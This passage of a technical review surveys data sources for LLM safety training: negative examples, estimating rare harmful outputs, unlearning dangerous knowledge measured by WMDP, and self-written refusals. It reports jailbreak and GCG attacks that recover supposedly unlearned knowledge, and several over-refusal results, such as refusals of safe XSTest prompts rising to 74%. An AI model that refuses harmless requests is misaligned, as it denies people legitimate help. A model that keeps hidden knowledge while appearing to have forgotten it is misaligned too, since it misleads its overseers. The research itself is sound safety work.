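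Roger, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested this with random passwords. Each was 16 tokens long and used an alphabet of 26 tokens, so a model that had learned nothing would give each correct token a probability of 1/26. Training had three phases:

1. Pythia 160M learned by SFT to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it against 2,560 particular passwords after the same word, with random passwords as the preferred answers. Each forbidden password appeared 60 times.
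3. SFT trained the model to produce 95% of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while the earlier training continued.

The model was never trained to imitate the remaining 5% of the forbidden passwords. If it had learned nothing usable about them from the penalties, it could do no better than chance on them after "reverse".

The model learned a little about the passwords, but not nearly enough to recite them. Its typical probability of a correct token was 13% above chance, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. The effect was consistent across eight runs and statistically significant. It made a correct guess of a full 16-token password about seven times as likely, but the probability was still below one in $10^{21}$.

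The experiment's conditions also favoured the effect. Roger measured each run at the point in the third phase when the held-out passwords were most likely, although random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance. The effect required the two different prefixes and freezing half the network in the second phase. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. The third phase also directly rewarded the model for outputting forbidden passwords, which ordinary safety training would not do.

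The experiment shows that this kind of leak is possible, but gives little reason to expect it in typical refusal training. Roger distinguishes it from jailbreaks, which mostly recover things the model could already write before safety training. A forged doctor's note teaches a model almost nothing new, but an expert's unpublished instructions for making a weapon might teach it something, even as a rejected answer. Roger also points out that anyone who can see a model's probabilities could look for suspiciously unlikely text.

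Using the model's own failures reduces this risk, since the model could already produce them. Some risk remains because an AI agent can come across a password or a bug while working, and its failure would then contain information that wasn't already in its weights.

### Failures too rare to sample

The trouble with waiting for the model's own failures is that the serious ones may hardly ever occur. If a failure has probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

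$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on average once in 100,000 samples, 10,000 samples have only about a 9.5% chance of containing a failure. A 95% chance requires about 300,000 samples, and collecting 100 failures for training would take about 10 million on average. Finding no failures in 10,000 samples is also weak reassurance, because the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000.

Rare failures still matter for a widely used model. ChatGPT reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour that occurred once in a million messages would appear about 2,500 times a day.

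### Searching for the prompt

One way around the problem is to choose the bad answer first and then look for a prompt that makes it likely. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) tried this with small chatbots trained on technical support chats, phone conversations and film subtitles. The researchers wrote 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid". For each reply, a search program changed the input one word at a time and kept the changes that made the reply more likely.

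A reply counted as a hit if the program found an input that made the reply's probability per word at least as high as the chatbot typically gave real replies. Some of the inputs seemed harmless, such as one mentioning Photoshop and Skype that made "you have no money" a likely reply.

Training then lowered the probability of the malicious reply to that input, with ordinary training steps mixed in, and stopped as soon as the reply no longer counted as a hit. Although a person wrote the bad answer and a program found the prompt, the chatbot trained only against answers it might plausibly give. The stopping rule worked much like the gate Mouiche and Bahi later proposed.

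He and Glass tested the chatbots on 500 other malicious replies as well, and tried adding 2,000 automatic paraphrases to the training list. These are the hit rates when the search could use any input:

| Chatbot | Training list: before / after | Test list: before / after / after with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 16.4% / 0% | 12.6% / 2% / 0% |
| Phone conversations | 27.8% / 3.8% | 27.6% / 13.4% / 2.6% |
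| Film subtitles | 40.7% / 5.8% | 36.6% / 12.2% / 6% |

The effect carried over to unseen replies, although many of these, such as "you are so stupid", were close variants of the training replies. Using more varied bad answers also helped considerably.

Training against whole sentences also made common words in the malicious list, such as "you" and "are", too unlikely in ordinary conversation. He and Glass solved this by exempting six common words and the end-of-sentence marker from this training. Afterwards, the chatbots' usual replies stayed almost the same.

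They also used the method on a failure that was very easy to sample, the chatbots' habit of giving the same dull reply to everything. On phone conversations, the most common reply made up 37.4% of all replies. Training the chatbot against any reply it was currently giving too often reduced this to 9.8%. The replies became much more varied, as expected from the softmax arithmetic when training lowers the probability of the most likely reply.

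The training again had a side effect. The end-of-sentence marker occurred in every bad example, so the chatbot began to ramble until He and Glass reduced the penalty on that marker. Some of its more varied replies were also unrelated to the conversation. Human judges still preferred the retrained chatbots' replies more often than the original ones on all three datasets, though many comparisons were ties.

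### Finding and estimating rare failures in newer models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that repeating the same request reveals many failures. They gave 313 plain harmful requests to five chat models. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

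An automated judge classified answers as harmful or safe, and its mistakes add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would do so at least once on about 63% of requests. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms don't explain all of the results, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled answers $y_i$ from this unsafe version, $q$, and corrected for the change:

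$$\hat{Q} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the target to give a certain answer, that answer has a weight of one thousandth. The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

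Answers from the unsafe version would be off-policy as negative examples, but the ratio in the formula measures how far off-policy each one is. Developers could use this ratio to discard answers that the target would almost never give.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the target model unchanged. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals while the method sorts the unfinished ones into groups, using the model's activations at first and a harmfulness score later. The method then copies answers from rare groups and drops some from common ones. Each answer carries a weight that corrects for this, so the final estimate is correct on average.

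The new method was tested on a small story-writing model that continued one prompt with a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would miss such stories about 84% of the time, while the best version of the new method missed them in about 3% of runs. Its estimates of the probability of a toxic story were still noisy, and by the paper's measure it was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling at making those estimates.

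That makes it more attractive for collecting examples than the twofold figure suggests. The target model writes every token, so the failures are on-policy, though many will share an opening because of the copying. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure does not show how probable it is.

Developers also need to know which rare failures are worth training against. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of test prompts to estimate how likely such failures are in a much larger set. They measure each prompt's probability $p$ of producing the bad behaviour and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. For the ten riskiest prompts, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least that high. They then extend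 the line to predict the score of the worst prompt in the larger set.

When 900 test prompts were used to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and a determined attacker can easily break that assumption. To save time, most of the tests measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword instead of judging complete answers.

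A small change of wording can make a rare failure common. Angell and colleagues used a second model to rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer about once in eight million tries when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the riskiest rewrite, which asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the estimate was 28%.

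At that rate, a few samples would yield an on-policy negative example that the model was quite likely to produce. Angell and colleagues didn't retrain the models on such cases, so they didn't test whether training on the easier wording would also prevent the rare failure on the original wording.

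## Forget sets for dangerous knowledge: experts, generated textbooks and the model's own answers

A model that almost never gives a dangerous answer may still contain the knowledge needed to write one. Developers use unlearning to try to remove that knowledge, so that even a successful jailbreak can't bring it out. To remove one memorised document, they can use the document itself as the forget set. But knowledge of a topic like biosecurity comes from countless ordinary papers and web pages, so the forget set has to be a representative sample, which can come from experts, another model or the model being unlearned.

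Forget sets for dangerous knowledge are usually plain text, with no request and no refusal. This makes sources easier to compare than in DPO, because only the author of that text matters, while the chosen and rejected responses in a DPO pair may have different authors.

### The WMDP questions and the experts' texts

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote four-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost over \$200,000. The published version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026) breaks down as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

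A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to such facts or is close to them. A question might be about reverse engineering software, for example, but not about attacking a power grid. Guessing gives a score of 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues note that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. They also argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, which is more doubtful.

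Experts curated the benchmark's forget sets. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* that the experts first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then chose subfields, found good databases and filtered them for relevant text. Someone would have to repeat this work for every new topic.

### A textbook from a topic name

Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It needs only the name of the topic and works in three steps:

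1. It lists 10 subfields.
2. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level, which makes 800 in total.
3. It writes five short textbook chapters for each bullet point.

The forget set consists of the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters. Zhu and colleagues compared it with the experts' set and two cheaper sets, both made with GPT-4o-mini. For the keyword set, the model listed key facts about the topic. For the filtered set, it picked out relevant passages from two large collections of pretraining text.

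The experiments used RMU, Circuit Breaker and ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) to unlearn each set from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives WMDP accuracy after unlearning, with the average percentage change on three tests of general ability in brackets. Before unlearning, Mistral scored 67.5% on biology and 41.5% on cybersecurity, and Llama scored 71% and about 47%.

| Topic, model and method | Experts | Textbook | Keyword facts | Filtered text |
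|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral, RMU | 30.9% (−5.2) | 30.9% (−9.4) | 45.7% (−4.8) | 31.7% (−11.2) |
| Biology, Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 28.0% (+0.3) | 31.8% (−9.9) | 37.5% (−5.9) | 37.5% (−22.4) |
| Biology, Mistral, ELM | 32.3% (−14.5) | 34.0% (−22.7) | 52.2% (−5.8) | 30.6% (−24.8) |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 27.8% (−4.2) | 49.2% (+0.3) | 71.2% (+0.2) | 56.7% (−10.4) |
| Biology, Llama, Circuit Breaker | 29.2% (−6.2) | 37.7% (−4.1) | 67.2% (+0.4) | 26.8% (−16.6) |
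| Biology, Llama, ELM | 56.7% (−1.3) | 45.0% (−6.1) | 51.3% (−6.6) | 39.6% (−15.8) |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, RMU | 24.4% (−1.8) | 24.4% (−2.4) | 23.0% (−0.3) | 26.6% (−14.9) |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, Circuit Breaker | 26.0% (−33.3) | 23.9% (−1.9) | 24.9% (−2.6) | 25.5% (−3.2) |
| Cybersecurity, Mistral, ELM | 26.5% (−8.4) | 26.5% (−6.8) | 32.0% (−4.7) | 29.4% (−14.9) |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 24.0% (−12.4) | 26.6% (−8.6) | 39.9% (−6.7) | 46.7% (−14.0) |
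| Cybersecurity, Llama, Circuit Breaker | 25.2% (−0.4) | 25.7% (0.0) | 29.6% (−0.4) | 26.9% (−11.1) |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, ELM | 28.4% (−4.7) | 35.9% (−2.8) | 35.2% (+1.5) | 45.5% (+0.1) |

To rank the sets, Zhu and colleagues combine both effects in one score:

$$U = -\tfrac{1}{2}S_f + \tfrac{1}{2}S_r$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in WMDP accuracy and $S_r$ is the change in general ability. On biology, $U$ averages 22.5 for the experts' set, 17.8 for the textbook, 14.5 for the filtered text and 8.7 for the keyword facts. The experts' set beat the textbook in five of the six combinations, so Zhu and colleagues are a little generous when they call the two comparable.

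On cybersecurity, the textbook scores higher than the experts' set, 17.3 to 15.0, but only because of one combination, Circuit Breaker on Mistral, where the experts' set severely damaged general ability. Without that combination, the experts' set is slightly ahead, 17.6 to 16.8. Human selection doesn't guarantee quality. A simpler cybersecurity set, which other researchers scraped from relevant sources and filtered by length or keywords, averaged only 4.3.

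The textbook method also worked on the Harry Potter novels, where it beat excerpts from the books in all six combinations (28.1 to 15.9 on average). This is surprising, since the excerpts are the text the model is supposed to forget. One likely reason is that much of a novel is ordinary narrative, which a model needs for other purposes, while a textbook is dense with the facts the test covers.

### Does variety explain the difference?

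Zhu and colleagues think the textbook does well because its text is varied. To test this, they removed the audiences, bullet points and subfields from the process and measured variety with Self-BLEU, which rises as the sentences in a set share more word sequences.

On biology, Self-BLEU rose from 0.76 with the full process to 0.93 with the simplest version, and $U$ fell from 17.8 to 14.2. On Harry Potter, $U$ fell from 28.1 to 21.7. But on cybersecurity, $U$ stayed between 16.9 and 17.8 no matter how repetitive the text became. Even on biology, the most repetitive version did better than the two intermediate ones.

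Later measurements count against variety as the main explanation. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much the texts in each set differ in meaning. The experts' biology set was the least varied of the five they compared, scoring 0.14, compared with 0.15 for the textbook and 0.34 for the filtered web text. Yet the experts' set worked best in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Off-topic passages also make a set more varied, so variety probably helps only when the text stays on the subject.

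### When the target writes its own forget set

Zhu and colleagues also came close to isolating the effect of which model writes the textbooks. They used the same process to generate textbooks with GPT-4o-mini, the target model itself, and the other of their two target models, then used each version for unlearning with Circuit Breaker. Mistral's textbooks worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better, but Llama did worse with its own biology textbook than with GPT-4o-mini's. A model's own text was therefore good enough in most cases, but not consistently better than text from another model.

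Xu and colleagues argue that the target should be the author. Let $p_f$ be the distribution of the text that the model ought to forget, $q$ the distribution of a substitute, and $g$ the average gradient that each produces. Under a smoothness assumption,

$$\lVert g(q) - g(p_f) \rVert \le L\,W_1(q, p_f)$$

where $L$ is a constant and $W_1$ measures the distance between the two distributions. A closer substitute therefore has a tighter bound on how far its training update can stray from the ideal one. The argument also needs the target's text to be closer to $p_f$ than another model's text, and Xu and colleagues assume this instead of proving it. They checked it on Harry Potter, where the target's text was closer to the topic than text from two other models, but they didn't unlearn the three versions to compare the results.

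BiForget first has the target model list points about a topic and write a short passage on each. It then adds 1,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and up to 1,000 question–answer pairs. It keeps a pair only if the target model gives a fairly high probability to even the least likely fifth of the pair's tokens, which suggests that the model has memorised the content. GPT-5 wrote the prompt templates, but the target model wrote all the text.

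Each cell in the table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy on WMDP biology, WMDP cybersecurity and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The original model scored 71.1%, 47.2% and 63.8%. OBLIVIATE is an earlier unlearning method from the same research group.

| Method | Experts | GPT-4o-mini's textbook | Target's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.4 / 26.3 / 59.1 | 33.0 / 27.2 / 45.0 | 26.5 / 28.6 / 62.7 |
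| ELM | 32.2 / 27.1 / 61.6 | 60.2 / 45.3 / 60.1 | 29.3 / 33.9 / 57.3 |
| OBLIVIATE | 32.1 / 25.7 / 61.7 | 59.2 / 28.0 / 57.5 | 24.4 / 26.5 / 61.0 |

Text written by the target model lowered the biology score most with all three methods, although that set was less than half the size of the others. On cybersecurity, the experts' set worked best with all three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity, which limits what it can write. A model may recognise the right answer without being able to produce it unprompted, and a forget set it writes itself would miss that knowledge.

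The two studies disagree on some of the comparisons they both made. Using ELM on Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues found that the textbook worked better than the experts' biology set (45% against 57%, where lower is better), but Xu and colleagues found that it worked much worse (60% against 32%). Training settings can evidently change which of two sources works better.

Xu and colleagues also attacked the unlearned models with an enhanced version of GCG. They report that models trained on the target's own text gave fewer correct answers under attack than models trained on the other sets. In their published example, a biology question, all four other models gave the correct answer under attack, while the BiForget model chose a wrong option. One example is weak evidence, since a model that guesses will be wrong three times out of four.

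### Forgetting one wording and keeping the fact

Training a model to forget even a well-chosen text may remove only that text's wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, demonstrated this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They first trained a model on the answers, to be certain it had memorized them, and then tried to remove some. One answer said that an author typically writes in English "to reach a global audience". NPO lowered this answer's probability score from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model now replied that she mainly writes in English.

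Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the squeezing effect. They sampled other answers from the original model and found that the most likely ones were closest in meaning to the answer they wanted to remove. These answers became more likely during NPO training and stayed that way. The unlearned answer was very likely at the start, and the alternatives that could gain the most probability were rephrasings of it.

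Their remedy, bootstrapping, also trains against what the model would say instead. The token version, BS-T, does this at each position $i$ of the listed answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} (1-\lambda)\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{v \in H_i} q_i(v)\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

$H_i$ contains the model's most likely tokens at that position (ten in the chosen setting), and $q_i$ gives their current probabilities, rescaled to sum to one and treated as fixed during the update. The first term lowers the probability of the listed token, and the second lowers the probabilities of the tokens in $H_i$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the listed token gets most of the weight.

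The sequence version, BS-S, samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(D_u) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{D}_u)$$

where $D_u$ contains the listed answers, $\hat{D}_u$ contains the sampled ones, and $\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss. Developers can sample once before training or keep sampling as the model changes, which keeps the negative examples on-policy.

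The token version may do less than its formula suggests. For any model,

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = 0$$

so pushing down every token in proportion to its own probability has no effect. If the top ten tokens hold nearly all the probability, the second term of BS-T is almost exactly such a push. What remains is close to gradient ascent with a step 20% smaller. The sequence version has a similar problem unless its sampling favours the likeliest answers, because equal pushes against purely random samples cancel out on average. Li, Wang and colleagues do sample high-confidence answers, and they report that the likeliest alternatives lost probability steadily under both versions. Part of the token version's benefit may still come from gentler training.

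### The gains over NPO and their cost

On WMDP, the main gain was in what the model kept. These are the results for Zephyr 7B, a chat model based on Mistral:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% |
| BS-T | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| BS-S | 26% | 27% | 54% |

NPO had already brought the biology score close to chance, so there was little room to lower it further. On MMLU, NPO lost 14 points and BS-S lost 4, but RMU, which doesn't use the model's own answers, lost only 3.

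TOFU's overall score combines forgetting with general usefulness. On Llama 3.1 8B, BS-S scored 0.64 against NPO's 0.63 when the model had to forget 10% of the data, 0.60 against 0.53 at 5%, and 0.49 against 0.44 at 1%. A model that had never seen the data to be forgotten scored 0.62 to 0.65.

Adding the model's own answers while keeping the loss the same tests the source of negative examples more directly. In the 10% setting, this raised the score for gradient ascent from 0.50 to 0.52 and left NPO's at 0.63. By this measure, the choice of loss mattered far more than the extra negative examples.

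Automatic scores can miss rephrasings, so Li, Wang and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and report that its scores favoured their methods. However, the published instructions for judging similarity are contradictory, because they define higher scores as better but the top score as identical meaning, which would be a failure to forget.

The damage to the model can also be much greater than on WMDP. When the sequence version was used to make Llama 2 7B unlearn the Harry Potter books, the model's score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.69 to 0.39. On TOFU, some of a 1-billion-parameter model's answers became garbled.

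*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) deals with rephrasings by giving the model an explicit new target. It deletes the memorised token from the model's predicted distribution at the positions that carry the most information. To remove paraphrases, it also deletes the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The model then learns to match what is left, and its predictions elsewhere stay the same. This avoids the cancellation in BS-T because a deleted token's target probability is zero.

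### What carries over to refusal training

Rephrasing is a problem for refusal training too. A model that has learned not to write one forged doctor's note may still write another with the same content. Sampling the model again after an update and training against its new outputs would catch some of these. In SEAS, training in stages helped, which is consistent with this idea.

But a forget set, unlike a refusal pair, doesn't include a preferred answer, so the model may give a made-up one. After the token version of bootstrapping, the model generated the false claim that the author wrote mostly in a Taiwanese dialect. TOFU counts this as successful forgetting, but a user with a medical question would be better off with a refusal than a fluent but false answer.

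Refusal can also depend on who is asking and why, whereas unlearning removes knowledge for everyone. Li, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and suggest giving approved users a version of the model without unlearning.

Unlearning can also remove harmless knowledge close to the topic, which is the counterpart of over-refusal. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the cybersecurity textbook from Mistral, the model's score on an ordinary computer security exam fell slightly, from 66.0% to 64.7%. With Circuit Breaker, it fell to 33.7% using the textbook and 26.0% using the experts' set. A broad average like MMLU can hide this loss, since Mistral's overall MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 57.4% with Circuit Breaker and the textbook. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured how often the unlearned models refused harmless requests.

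### A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone

Researchers often treat WMDP accuracy as a direct measure of forgetting. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, describes it as reflecting whether a model "has truly forgotten" the knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues supported this reading for their own method by reporting that neither adversarial attacks nor simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could recover the answers.

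The clearest counterexample is *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which alters Zephyr 7B's activations while the model runs and leaves its weights unchanged. This lowered the model's WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, about as far as real unlearning does, and its MMLU score by less than one point. All the knowledge was still in the weights, so anyone who could switch off the redirection would get it back. The successful attacks in the example from Xu and colleagues suggest that methods that change the weights can also leave knowledge behind.

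A score close to 25% may even mean that the model has lost too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions to be about harmless knowledge. A model that guesses on the dangerous questions and keeps its original 58% accuracy on the harmless ones would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

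That figure is for Gemma 2 9B. For Mistral 7B, which started at 41.5%, the same calculation gives about 28%. Most of Mistral's cybersecurity scores in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues were below that, so unlearning probably removed some harmless knowledge or made the model worse at answering multiple-choice questions.

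## Refusals and harmless answers generated by the model itself

Refusal training data, unlike a forget set, includes good answers. These often come from a person or a stronger model, which can cause its own problems. In several methods from 2026, the target model writes the good answers as well as the bad ones. A model that needs safety training doesn't refuse reliably, so developers first have to find a way to make it refuse.

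### Ask for a refusal, then remove the instruction

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, worked with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training a model to reason can weaken its earlier safety training, and restoring the safety can then damage the reasoning, a cost known as the safety tax. Their method has four steps:

1. They put a short instruction in front of each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse.
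2. A frozen copy of the target model writes one answer, including its reasoning. It answers harmless prompts without any added instruction.
3. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, checks all the answers, and the unsafe ones are thrown out.
4. They delete the instruction and fine-tune the target on the remaining prompts and answers.

The model thus learns to give the same refusal without the instruction it previously needed. Step 4 is plain SFT, so no harmful answer appears in training.

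The prompts came from SafeChain, a public set of about 40,000 harmful and harmless prompts with answers from a larger DeepSeek model. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training answers | HarmBench: harmful answers | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | XSTest safe prompts refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1 |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 24.4% | 28.1% | 37.6% | 78.0 |
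| SafeChain's original answers | 41.2% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 78.7 |
| The model's own (ThinkSafe) | 9.1% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4 |

Training on the fixed reasoning raised over-refusal most, which fits the earlier evidence on stock refusals, though that training set had only 1,000 examples. SafeChain is a fairer comparison because it used the same prompts. But the larger model had no instruction to refuse, so the two sets of answers differ in more than which model wrote them.

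The instruction seems essential. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling five answers per prompt without the instruction and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. After training on these answers, the failure rate averaged over XSTest and three tests of harmful answers was 21.3%, slightly worse than before training (19.6%) and far worse than with ThinkSafe (4.5%). But the all-five rule severely handicapped this method. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has only a 3% chance of passing, so the training set mostly contained prompts the model already refused. Keeping any safe answer would have been a better test.

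### Why a model's own answers should do less damage

The argument for self-written answers is that training on them changes the model little. In SFT, the gradient on a target token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Text that the model already predicts well therefore produces small updates, which should disturb the weights used for mathematics or coding less. Qwen3 1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's training answers and 7.35 on those in STAR-1, which a larger model wrote. These figures correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.14.

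Lee and colleagues put the argument in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Let $r$ be any distribution over answers that pass the safety filter. Then

$$\text{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \text{KL}(r \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{+})$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the starting model's answer passes, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+}$ is the starting model restricted to answers that pass. The first term is the same whoever writes the answers. The second is zero only if the answers follow the model's own distribution, so another author always adds something unless its accepted answers have the same distribution.

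This gives a fairly strong guarantee on harmless prompts. The filter rejected only 0.74% of Qwen3 8B's answers to them, and filtering can't change the average accuracy of the answers by more than the share it removes. The guarantee is weaker on harmful prompts, because the added instruction changes which refusals the model writes. The result also applies only to the training answers, and fine-tuning on them could still affect how the model performs on a mathematics exam.

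The best direct test swapped training sets between two models of similar size. Qwen3 1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model each generated a training set using the same refusal instruction, and each then trained on the other's. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3's score dropped by 22.6 points, compared with about half a point when it trained on its own answers. The source of the answers therefore mattered a lot here, even with the same prompts and procedure.

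The exchange had more mixed results for safety. The DeepSeek model's average failure rate fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3's answers but by only 8.0 points when it trained on its own, since a model that is poor at refusing also writes poor refusals to learn from.

The form of the refusals can matter as much as which model wrote them. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from Qwen3 4B's own refusals, its reasoning score fell from 77.2 to 57.8. The gain for Qwen3 8B in the table above is probably not a real improvement in reasoning. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 7 to 11 points under every training method, including the fixed reasoning. On the other three tests, its average barely changed with ThinkSafe, from 84.5 to 84.7.

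### The prompts the model would not refuse

ThinkSafe's filter discarded only 0.16% of Qwen3 8B's answers to harmful prompts. The same model gave the wanted responses much less often in *Safety for Whom?*, by López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues at Multiverse Computing (2026). They wanted it to refuse requests for political propaganda and manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, as a civics tutor might need to.

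Qwen3 8B was instructed to refuse about 40,000 generated requests for political persuasion, with one attempt at each. The requests varied in subtopic, length and the user's supposed political views. The model produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of them (19.88%).

The two discard rates measure different things. Llama Guard accepts any answer it classifies as safe, and its rules on elections cover false information about voting but not persuasion. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to check that the model had actually refused. Still, a fifth of the prompts is a large gap, and those prompts probably aren't a random sample. Training is likely to be most needed on prompts that the model answers even when instructed to refuse, and a pipeline that silently drops failures would leave them out.

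They tried two repairs for prompts where the model failed to refuse. The first retried each prompt with the same instruction and then with a stronger one, which left only 79 prompts (0.20%) without a refusal. The second reused a neutral refusal that the model had written for a different prompt. This took less compute, but it brought back the stock refusal on the prompts that were hardest to refuse.

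It is unclear whether closing the gap makes the trained model better. López-Ávila and colleagues don't rank the strategies by performance, and every version of the refusal data made the model refuse far more political requests. The coverage figures show only that retrying fills the training set.

Training on the completed set of refusals, with nothing harmless mixed in, raised refusal of the targeted political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training data was entirely political. But refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, which only look sensitive, rose from 2% to 74%, even though the model had written nearly all the training refusals itself. Any harmless phrase in the training prompts could still become a refusal trigger.

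### Who should write the harmless answers

To limit over-refusal, López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 harmless prompts from SafeChain, once with the larger model's original answers and once with answers written by Qwen3 8B. Using the model's own answers cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% when the training refusals came from single attempts, and from 25.2% to 4.4% when they included borrowed ones. Unsafe answers became slightly more common.

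However, the answers differed in more than their source. WildGuard had checked that the model's own answers were not refusals, but nobody had checked the external ones. If some of the external answers were refusals of harmless prompts, they could have caused part of the over-refusal.

In a separate comparison, adding the same check to Qwen3's own harmless answers made no significant difference. This suggests that the check matters little for the model's own answers, but it doesn't show how many bad answers the external set contained. XSTest refusals varied by up to 8 points between two runs of the same recipe, so the 10-point drop is less certain than the 21-point one.

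The training loss makes the comparison harder to interpret. On harmless examples, López-Ávila and colleagues penalised any change from the original model's predictions on the answers, rather than training the model to imitate them. An external answer therefore couldn't teach the model a foreign style. It could only preserve the model's behaviour on text the model would rarely generate, whereas the model's own answer preserves it on text the model would probably generate. This may be why the model's own answers worked better, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

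### Pairs on either side of the boundary

General harmless data helped less with harmless questions close to the forbidden ones. López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. In one pair, the harmless prompt asked what role the Australian Border Force had played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asked the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious.

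They added about 5,000 harmless prompts from such pairs to the training data, along with the model's own answers, and tested the result on 1,539 new pairs. Refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, or by about 443 prompts. Refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, or by about 64 prompts. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for requests for political essays, but perhaps not for requests about weapons.

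The benefit did not extend to XSTest. In another comparison, adding checked pairs cut false refusals on the test pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left XSTest refusals at 13.2%. For a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, false refusals on the pairs likewise fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while XSTest refusals rose slightly.

The next table gives averages over two runs with longer training:

| Training data for Qwen3 8B | Political requests refused | Unsafe answers, general tests | XSTest safe prompts refused | Harmless pair prompts refused |
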